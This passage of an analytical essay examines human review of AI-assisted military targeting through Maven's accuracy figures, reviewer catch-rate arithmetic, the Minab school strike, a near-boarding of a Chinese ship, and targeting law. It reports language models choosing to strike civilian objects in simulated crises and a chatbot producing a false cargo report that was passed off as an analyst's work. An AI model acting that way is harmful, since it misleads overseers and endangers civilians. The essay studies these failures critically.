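Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports a higher figure from earlier in the project. A week after combat trials began, Maven's first algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy. Finding any vehicle in video from a familiar drone is a different task from identifying a tank in several kinds of imagery, so the difference between the figures doesn't mean that Maven got worse.

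In 2021, Defense One reported that an experimental US Air Force target-recognition model was right only about 25 percent of the time on data from a different sensor and angle, while its confidence in its answers was 90 percent. An approver who saw only the confidence figure would have had no reason to doubt the model. Both figures are rough because they come from spoken remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about a prototype.

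None of these figures measures the error rate of approved strikes. A tank that the software misses usually isn't attacked, and a tractor that it mistakes for a tank is struck only if everyone who looks at the image afterwards also misses the error. Many targets also come from human sources, intercepted messages or old files and don't depend on image recognition. The share of strikes that hit the wrong thing could therefore be far lower than the 40 percent of tanks that Maven failed to identify. It could also be high in a campaign where every tank is correctly identified, if judgements about who lives in a house are often wrong.

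The figures also predate today's software. Image recognition has improved since 2024, and Maven has added language models, but no newer test of Maven's accuracy seems to be public. Newer tests do exist for language models on their own. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 made decisions for countries in conflict. All three chose to strike civilian objects in some simulations. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 an average of 0.90 times.

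Drinkall used commercial models that had not been adapted for military use and have since been replaced by newer ones. The models chose actions from a menu in an invented crisis, and nobody approved or refused their choices. Still, the fourfold difference between two models of similar age means that the number of bad proposals reaching an approver can depend heavily on which product the army bought.

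### What a catch rate does to 1,000 recommendations

An invented example shows how the system's errors and the approver's errors combine. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an approver rejects 30 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. The approver then approves 70 wrong and 855 sound recommendations, so 7.6 percent of the 925 approvals are wrong.

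In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *m* the share of those that the approver lets through, and *r* the share of sound recommendations that the approver rejects, then:

share of approvals that are wrong = *e* × *m* ÷ (*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*))

If independent evidence, such as a fresh image of each site, raised the approver's catch rate to 80 percent, only 20 wrong recommendations would remain among 875 approvals, or 2.3 percent. The table adds two rows that use the rates from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. That experiment did not involve targeting, so these rows only illustrate the arithmetic.

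| Approver | Wrong approvals | Sound approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of errors, rejects 5% of sound proposals | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| Has independent evidence, catches 80%, rejects 5% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Sees only the overall advice (catches 43.8%, rejects 32.2%) | 56 | 610 | 8.4% |
| Also sees advice by input and explanations (catches 35.4%, rejects 22.6%) | 65 | 697 | 8.5% |

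The approver who sees only the overall advice catches more errors than the one who catches 30 percent, but a larger share of the resulting strikes is wrong because the first approver also rejects so many sound proposals. Adding the explanations hardly changes that share, but the army strikes more targets, including nine more by mistake. A commander who looked only at the overall score would count the explanations as an improvement.

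An approver with independent evidence prevents 50 more mistaken strikes than one without it. If each fresh image takes ten minutes, avoiding each of those mistakes takes about three hours and 20 minutes of work. The result depends on the assumed 80 percent, which may be realistic for a school with children in the yard, but no image would get near that figure for a man whom software has linked to an armed group through his phone.

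All errors in the example are also equally easy to catch. In practice, an approver is likely to catch obvious errors, such as a target in the middle of a lake, and miss those that look exactly like sound recommendations. If analysts earlier in the chain have removed the obvious errors, the approver's catch rate on the rest may be much lower than in a test that mixes easy and hard cases.

### How much of the decision comes from the person

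Researchers can measure a catch rate only if they know which recommendations were wrong. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) test a measure that doesn't require this knowledge. It estimates how much of a decision comes from the person rather than the system. They call the person's share causal responsibility, which is different from accountability or duty.

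The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. Let *X* be the person's decision and *Y* the system's classification. *H*(*X*) is how uncertain an observer is about the person's decision, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is how uncertain the observer remains after seeing what the system said. The person's share is:

Resp(*X*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

If an officer always does what the system says, an observer who has seen the system's output knows the decision in advance, so the officer's share is zero. The share is one if the officer's decisions have no connection with the output.

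Suppose software classifies 1,000 buildings and labels half of them military. An officer overrules it in one case in ten, equally often in each direction. An observer who doesn't know the software's answer has one bit of uncertainty about each of the officer's decisions, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the answer reduces this to −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the officer's share is 47 percent. If the officer disagrees in only one case in a hundred, the share falls to 8 percent. The share is therefore different from the percentage of cases that the officer decides.

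Douer and Meyer also calculate what the share should be if people make the best possible use of a system. They tested this prediction on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each had to decide whether a rectangle was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items were longer on average, but the two groups overlapped in length, so nobody could be certain. A red or green signal showed how a classification system had judged the same item. The weaker system classified 69 percent of each kind correctly and the better one 87 percent. For half of the students, the groups overlapped so much that they could judge only about as well as the weaker system. The others could judge about as well as the better one.

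| Student's own judgement | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except where students with weak judgement used the good system. These students should have almost always followed its signal, but they overestimated their own ability and contributed nearly four times as much as they should have. In this case, the larger human share in the decision made the result worse than what the system achieved alone.

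The prediction of 12 percent is for a person who has a little information of their own. For someone with none, the model implies zero, because the best they can do is follow the recommendation, and their decision then adds nothing to the system's. Douer and Meyer didn't test this case, since all their students could see the rectangle. An officer would be in this position if his screen showed a proposed target and a score, and he had no way to look at anything else. He could refuse some targets arbitrarily, but that would raise his share in the decisions without making him any better at catching errors, because the measure counts any departure from the system's recommendation, whether or not it is justified.

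Applying this calculation to a real targeting cell would require the system's negative answers as well as its positive ones, so a list of proposed targets alone isn't enough. An army would also have to include sites the software had dismissed and record what officers decided about them.

The measure also depends on how the designers set the system's threshold. Douer and Meyer consider a system that can tell defective items from intact ones as well as the good system can, but flags items far more readily. It catches 99.6 percent of defective items but also flags 65 percent of intact ones, so a red signal is right only about half the time. The predicted share for a person with weak judgement then rises from 12 to 73 percent. If designers tuned a targeting system never to miss a missile store, its reviewers would likewise have to do most of the sorting, but they would be no better than before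 at telling a missile store from an ordinary warehouse.

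## Two errors that began in the intelligence: the Minab school and the Chinese ship

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a higher toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

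The American military had the building on its target list as an IRGC facility, and nobody who reviewed the target before the launch removed it.

### What is public about the inquiry

Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an investigation in March. Most of what is public about how the school became a target comes from officials who took part in that investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said they could share only part of what they knew. The Pentagon has not released the investigators' report, so outsiders can't compare it with the officials' account.

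The delay has lasted most of the year. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October unnamed sources said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, although officials had described it as nearly complete for months (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). As of 22 November the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary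 of reporting in The Atlantic.

The House's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished, as it did in October. Negotiators were still working on the bill on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

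The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility either. Members of Congress complained of this in a letter of 8 October, published by Rep. Crow's office (2026), more than six months after a preliminary internal review reportedly found American forces responsible. President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, and in July he said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

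### How a barracks became a school

The old classification had some basis, because the school building used to lie inside the perimeter of the IRGC compound. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall went up between the two between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the New York Times, dates the wall and a separate entrance to 2016. Bloomberg did its own analysis and found that the work appeared complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows marked out for assembly and play markings on the ground.

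These changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school operated openly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Albergotti, who writes for the news site Semafor, calls the changes subtle, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg call them clear evidence. Both may be right, because a new wall that is easy to miss in a single photograph becomes obvious when an analyst compares that photograph with an older one.

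The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, after the wall had gone up and the playground had appeared. That makes the failure more puzzling, because the planners may have had a picture of a school on file. They may have failed to recognise it because the resolution was poor, or because they thought they already knew what the building was and used the picture only to locate it.

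### The note that never reached the target list

In 2019 at least one American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody updated its entry.

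The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Minab was not the first place with outdated records, as some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, an agency spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

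Maven finds potential targets by cross-referencing public and secret information, including the agency's databases, according to Defense One. Air Force Times reports that people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated intelligence provided by the agency. If an entry in those databases is outdated, Maven can read it correctly and still display false information.

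Connecting the two systems would have made the note available, but it would not have ensured that anyone acted on it. If the target database had imported the note automatically, a planner would have seen an entry classified as an IRGC facility with a note that the site had been modified. He might have removed the building from the list, asked for a new image, or assumed that whoever kept the entry had read the note and left the classification alone for a reason. To protect the school, the military also needed a rule against striking a target until someone had resolved any conflict between its records.

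Because Maven combines so many sources, a user could easily conclude that it shows everything American intelligence knows about a building. In this case, the most important thing American intelligence knew was in a tool that didn't feed the target list.

### From the list to the launch

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf, was high on the list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day.

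In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare such lists, which included deciding how each target served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. They were describing the preparation of lists, not how long anyone spent looking at Minab.

Further checks were available after that. Target vetting is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether the command started the vetting process. Former military leaders told Albergotti that people would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strikes.

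Nobody from Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine. They were not mandatory. These teams map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are present and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. The Biden administration had built up the teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting the staff of several by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials also described a decision not to involve the team in planning, so even a larger team might have been left out.

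The officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised doubts about Minab. It could help because the team starts from a different question. An intelligence analyst who asks whether the IRGC still uses a compound may look up the compound's entry, while someone who asks where the children in the area go during the day has a reason to look at maps, school listings and playgrounds. But the team would have been short of time too. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets over three twelve-hour days would have had about 22 minutes for each target, compared with just over two minutes for one person working alone.

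Nothing made public so far establishes who gave the final approval, what that person saw or how long they took. The officials did say that confidence in the classification remained high at every stage.

That confidence would be reassuring if the stages had been independent. The traditional process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who turn intelligence into plans for strikes), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Even if each of these six groups missed a wrong classification half the time, the chance that all six would miss it is 0.5^6, or less than 2 percent, provided they checked separately. If all six relied only on the same wrong database entry, the chance would be 100 percent. Lawyers and launch crews have little reason to question a building's classification, since their own jobs start from it. The high confidence at Minab suggests that the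 stages were closer to relying on a single entry than to checking separately.

### The dispute over what the AI did

The officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected the system to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials didn't know why those people expected this.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has since given Maven a function for re-examining the intelligence behind a target. The software could therefore do more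 than it did in February, but the addition doesn't show that Palantir had promised such a function earlier.

In an article from 18 March, Albergotti blames people. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that staff select in advance, and probably came from a list the United States has compiled over decades. They said that people failed to recognise the changes in the images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that doesn't verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying profession that withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

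The two accounts are mostly compatible. The old entry explains why the building was listed as a military site, and reliance on Maven may explain why some reviewers didn't look for such an error. Palantir could be right that its software worked as designed, and the officials could also be right that people trusted it to do something it wasn't designed for.

Albergotti's further claim that AI would probably not have made this mistake is more doubtful. Software that compares satellite images might well have found the wall, but according to his own sources, reviewers normally send a target to such software only after they have noticed an anomaly. Some staff at Central Command were counting on software to tell them about anomalies. If both descriptions are accurate, they were waiting for a warning from software whose best check would run only after a person had become suspicious.

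No available report shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The officials say staff entered the site into Maven and that Maven's recommendations for the first day included it. Their account doesn't establish how much the ranking depended on AI and how much on the planners' own priorities. It also isn't public whether Claude processed anything about the site. A former CIA director said at a conference that he believed a human had made the decision, with AI helping with targeting (NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026)). NDTV presents his remark as a rejection of the reports about overreliance, but he was giving an opinion, and a person can make a decision while relying too heavily on software.

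The strike might have happened even without Maven. The wrong entry would still have existed, and planners who wanted to hit the IRGC's navy could have taken the site from the same list by hand. But staff who needed hours for work that now takes minutes could hardly have prepared so many targets in the same few days. They would have had to use a shorter list or start earlier, and the school might then have dropped off the list, or stayed on it and been destroyed anyway. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour either outcome, so it doesn't justify claiming either that AI killed the children or that it had nothing to do with their deaths.

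### Khlaaf's premises at Minab

The case supports Khlaaf's conclusion, because people approved a wrong target and their approval protected nobody. Minab should have been an easy case for human review. The building didn't move, the military had known the site for years, and the error was visible from above, whereas no photograph can settle whether a particular man belongs to an armed group. Khlaaf's word "typically" allows for exceptions, and a fixed site on a long-standing list was the kind of target most likely to be one.

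Her first premise, that a person can't check a recommendation because it draws on thousands of data points, holds up less well. At Minab, a reviewer didn't need to go through Maven's inputs, since one current image or a search for the school might have been enough. Reading every record connected to the target database would have taken far longer and could still have failed, because the analyst's note wasn't among them.

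Without hindsight, the reviewers would have had to search for all 1,000 targets to find the one that was a school, but this was feasible. At two minutes each, the searches would take about 33 hours, or less than two hours per person for a staff of 20. Some would turn up harmless coincidences, such as a school on the next street. If one search in twenty raised a doubt and each doubt took an hour to resolve, that would add 50 hours, or two and a half per person. Spending ten minutes on a fresh image of every target would take each person a little over eight hours. The images would have to exist already, and some sites have no public traces, but a schedule of several days had room for these checks if commanders had wanted them.

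One could defend a weaker form of the premise. The number of sources may have led people to assume that someone, or something, had already compared them, and so discouraged a check that was easy to make. This fits the report that staff expected Maven to flag problems, but nobody has published evidence of what individual reviewers thought.

Opacity seems to have played little part. Anyone could understand why the site was on the list, because its entry identified it as an IRGC facility. Even a perfect explanation of how Maven had ranked the target would have led back to that entry and made the recommendation look sound.

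The officials said time was short, with only a few days for more than 1,000 targets. No public evidence shows that an approver had only seconds for Minab. The error had gone uncorrected since at least 2019, through several reviews that were not under wartime pressure. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to check the building again.

Automation bias fits better, because the officials describe a near-textbook error of omission at Central Command. But it is hard to tell trust in a machine from trust in an official record. People also accepted the entry during the earlier reviews, and an officer in 1995 might have believed a paper file from the same agency just as firmly. The software may have added to that trust, and the inquiry's interviews with service members could show by how much.

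One strike is almost no evidence of how often the system is wrong, but it does show that an error rate is a poor measure of harm. If the school had been the only mistake among the first day's thousand targets, the process would have been right 99.9 percent of the time, and more than 150 people would still have died. The school may not have been the only mistake. According to the October letter to Hegseth, reporting and independent analysis indicate that the United States was responsible for a strike the same day on a youth sports hall in Lamerd, which killed 21 civilians, though the Pentagon denies it.

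### A ship with the wrong cargo

In the second case the AI made the error itself. On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

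Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary of what CNN found. In the spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch, based in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted signals from government databases and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

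The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to write it and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers can recognise a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but in the standard format it looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources, and military readers are used to relying on such documents. If the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo, someone might have asked for the manifest on the first day. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargames programme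 at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says that bad intelligence officers always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the data's origin.

This makes the ship case different from a targeting list. An officer who opens Maven knows that software is involved and can, at least in principle, be on guard. The people who received this report apparently didn't know software was involved. Training them to resist automation bias would have done little good if they thought they were reading a colleague's judgement.

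CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't judge whether the chatbot confused two similar materials or invented something. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial product or a government system, though a former senior official said the government's internal tools aren't necessarily very different from commercial ones. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command didn't respond to CNN's questions, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, so there is no official version to compare with the four sources' account.

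Nobody has explained how the error came to light, which matters most for judging the value of human review. Ynet's summary says that officials decided to scrutinise the report, but not who they were or why they did it. Keating notes that CNN's report doesn't make clear how the error was discovered or exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Perhaps a rule requires a second look before Americans board a foreign ship. Perhaps one officer thought the claim odd, or someone happened to know what the ship was carrying. Of these, only a rule would also protect the next ship.

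### What the caught error shows

The incident shows that people can stop an operation based on a false AI-assisted report, even at a late stage. But the review failed for most of the process. After the report left the analyst, other people planned an operation around it, and nobody is known to have objected until the last moment.

The error about the Chinese ship may have been caught partly because it involved a single decision, and a mistake could obviously have led to fighting with China. The Minab site was one of more than a thousand targets, and everyone who handled it reportedly believed it was an ordinary military one. The claim about the ship was also probably simple to check. If the analyst started from the manifest, a reviewer could reread it and ask someone who understood the material. This is an inference, because CNN's sources didn't describe the check, but it would be the equivalent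 of looking at a new photograph of the school.

One missed error and one caught error can't show how often reviewers catch errors. Missed errors become public when they kill many people in a place that journalists can identify, and caught errors become public when somebody talks. A false report that led officers to search a harmless ship or bomb an empty building might never become public. To estimate how often reviewers catch errors, the Pentagon would have to review a sample of AI-assisted reports, including ones that caused no trouble, and establish which were wrong and at what stage anyone noticed.

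## What law and policy require of the person who approves

The main treaty rules on targeting require an attacker to verify that a target is military. They don't mention a human in the loop or specify how people and software should divide the work. An officer's approval therefore doesn't make a strike lawful if nobody has checked the target. But a commander who approves a strike within five seconds may be acting lawfully if his staff spent a month verifying the target and he has good reason to trust them.

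### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a protected object. If it becomes apparent before the strike that the target isn't military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. The duty to verify covers planners as well as the approver, so an army can't meet it just by showing that someone gave final approval.

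The United States never joined the Protocol, but it accepts a similar duty in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. According to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, the Manual requires "feasible precautions to verify" that targets are military objectives. This wording looks slightly weaker than the Protocol's "everything feasible". If staff could study a new image, search public listings and call someone who knows the street, the Protocol seems to require all three, while the Manual might let the commander choose among them. The difference may be small in practice, because both versions depend on what counts as feasible.

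The Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. If there is doubt about whether a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is being used for military ones, the attacker must presume that it isn't. These presumptions protect people only if somebody has a doubt. The officers who reviewed the school in Minab reportedly had high confidence that it was a military building. Christo's score didn't show how mixed the evidence was, and that mixed evidence was the reason to presume he was a civilian.

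Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues more broadly that operators cannot comply with the law if they can't see that a system's inferences are unreliable. The law assumes that decision-makers have the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement, but these operators are applying the law to a picture of the situation that they cannot test.

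Relying on a system can be reasonable if the army has tested it under similar conditions, so that conclusion is too strong if it means that approvers must be able to test everything themselves. But Human Rights Watch also argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, that simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways it fails, and that data from one war may be a poor test for another. An army that hasn't done the testing can't use the system's reliability to justify a cursory review.

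### When the attacker chose to be short of time

Article 57 doesn't define "feasible". The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several NATO states adopted similar wording when they ratified Additional Protocol I.

Suppose a commander wants 960 targets approved by morning, and his four officers have two minutes for each. They can't obtain and study a new image in that time. On a permissive reading, a quick look at the file is then enough, because nothing more is practicable. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on operational constraints, but argues that a party can't create time pressure and then use it as an excuse for not taking precautions. An army remains responsible for choosing an AI-enabled method that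 leaves less time for verification.

A serious argument for the permissive reading is that military considerations count, and speed can be one of them. If the commander strikes only 96 targets on the first night, mobile missile launchers among the other 864 may move or fire. Attackers usually choose when to attack, so almost all time pressure in a planned operation is partly self-imposed. If such pressure never counted, a commander could hardly ever lawfully use surprise.

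At its extreme, though, the permissive reading would let an army reduce its legal duties by buying faster software or setting a higher quota. The wording of Article 57 suggests a reading between the two, because the duty applies to those who *plan* an attack, including whoever set the pace. The officer with two minutes may have done everything feasible for him, but the commander who demanded 960 approvals still has to show that the military need for speed justified the loss of verification.

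A launcher that is about to drive away may justify a quick decision, but a warehouse that will still be there next week usually won't. The commander could have his officers approve the launchers first and then spend an hour on the warehouse. The Israeli military would struggle to justify its reported 20-second reviews of junior militants by a shortage of time, because much of the pressure came from its own demand for more targets. The American case is less clear, because surprise mattered on the first day of the war in Iran, but many targets were fixed sites that staff could have checked beforehand.

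If a commander says there was no time for a better check, a lawyer should ask what would have gone wrong if he had waited. Article 57 doesn't spell out this test, and a government could reject it.

### How an approver takes software outside the Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on military autonomy, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023. *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg about the September 2026 Geneva talks, still cites that version.

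The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. According to the text DiNapoli quotes, a semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that proposes a warehouse as a target for an officer to approve does not fire anything, so it can fall outside the directive even if the officer accepts every proposal.

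DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, cites an example from Michael Meier, a senior legal adviser to the Army. At a 2020 demonstration called Project Convergence, the Army tested three connected technologies. TITAN, a ground station, combined data from several sources. Prometheus used that data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Together they covered much of the kill chain, but the directive did not apply to them because none was a weapon system.

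Many such tools also do not receive the formal legal review that the United States gives new weapons. DiNapoli concludes that an American target-nomination system like Israel's Gospel would have "no public-facing governance" unless it were built into a weapon. The law of war, internal targeting procedures and secret orders would still apply to its use, but no public policy sets out how well such a system must perform or what the person who approves its targets must be able to check.

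Having an approver therefore has a legal effect, regardless of how well that person reviews the targets. If software passes targets straight to a missile battery, it may form part of an autonomous weapon. If an officer clicks "accept" in between, the army can describe the same software as decision support. Khlaaf's claim that the distinction is superficial matters in practice because an approver who adds nothing can still move a system out of the directive's reach.

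DiNapoli would close the gap by applying a standard of meaningful human control to developing, selecting and engaging targets. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. He supports using AI in targeting and doesn't want to require a person at one fixed point. He thinks asking whether someone is in the loop overlooks the people who influence the system earlier and sets no minimum for what the person in the loop must contribute.

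The directive requires appropriate judgement, which is not the same as a human in the loop, so it also isn't the source of Admiral Cooper's promise that people always make the final decision. A requirement for a human in the loop can come from rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may use force. In 2021 an American colonel explained that these rules still required a human in the loop for defences against small drones. Three years later Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

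Commanders can change rules of engagement without a new law or a public debate. In the first week of the war in Iran, Defense Secretary Hegseth boasted that it had "no stupid rules of engagement". He didn't say that officers had stopped approving targets, and Cooper said they hadn't, but the public can't read the orders that would show what approval involved.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for faster adoption and for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's models. Such contracts prevent the supplier from imposing limits stricter than the law. Safeguards then depend more on existing law and the Pentagon's own policy, neither of which requires a human in the loop for every strike.

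Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and in autonomous lethal weapons. The company had received a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model the department approved for classified settings. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), tensions followed the news that American forces had used Claude in their January raid on Venezuela. When Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" on 5 March.

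The military kept using Claude in Iran. Sources told the Washington Post that it would continue until it found a replacement, according to Responsible Statecraft. Meanwhile, Anthropic was discussing a possible new deal with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering. Regardless of its opinion of Anthropic, the military evidently found the model hard to replace in the middle of a campaign.

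Neither of Anthropic's limits covered the use most relevant to Khlaaf's argument, in which a model helps propose targets and an officer approves them, even after only a brief look. A company can forbid autonomous weapons and still allow this. The two sides argued about strikes that nobody approves, and neither made the quality of an approval an issue. A contract could require independent evidence or a minimum review time, but the supplier would need access to the military's records to know whether officers complied.

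In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) reported in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that senators were taking steps to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's development and use of AI, but warned that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. A law limited to autonomous weapons would leave one such gap, because it wouldn't cover how American forces used Maven before the Minab strike.

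### What the states agreed in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts especially indiscriminate or injurious weapons. On the night of 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a non-binding report with elements for a possible international instrument. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the group reached consensus on these elements but left the instrument's legal nature open.

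The report's definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with resulting loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, a system that waits for an officer's approval falls outside it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording may also cover much more.

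Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which implied that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station wouldn't have counted. The adopted wording allows a looser connection, and its test is what a combination is *capable* of doing. Read literally, it could cover sensors and analytical software simply because they may contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting. The group's chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

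His reading could matter for decision support systems. Suppose an army connects target-ranking software to a launcher that could fire by itself, but sets the launcher to wait for approval. The combined system could act without a person, even though it currently doesn't. If the definition covers such a system, adding an approver would no longer be enough to exempt the software from the rules. The text leaves this open, and states that want a narrow definition will surely resist his reading.

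Citing the Washington Post, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Fakti.bg, relaying the same investigation, describes a narrower requirement that a person check *certain* military targets before a strike. Requiring review of every target would have amounted to a ban on autonomous attacks, but the narrower rule might still have let AI attack incoming missiles or enemy radars without human review.

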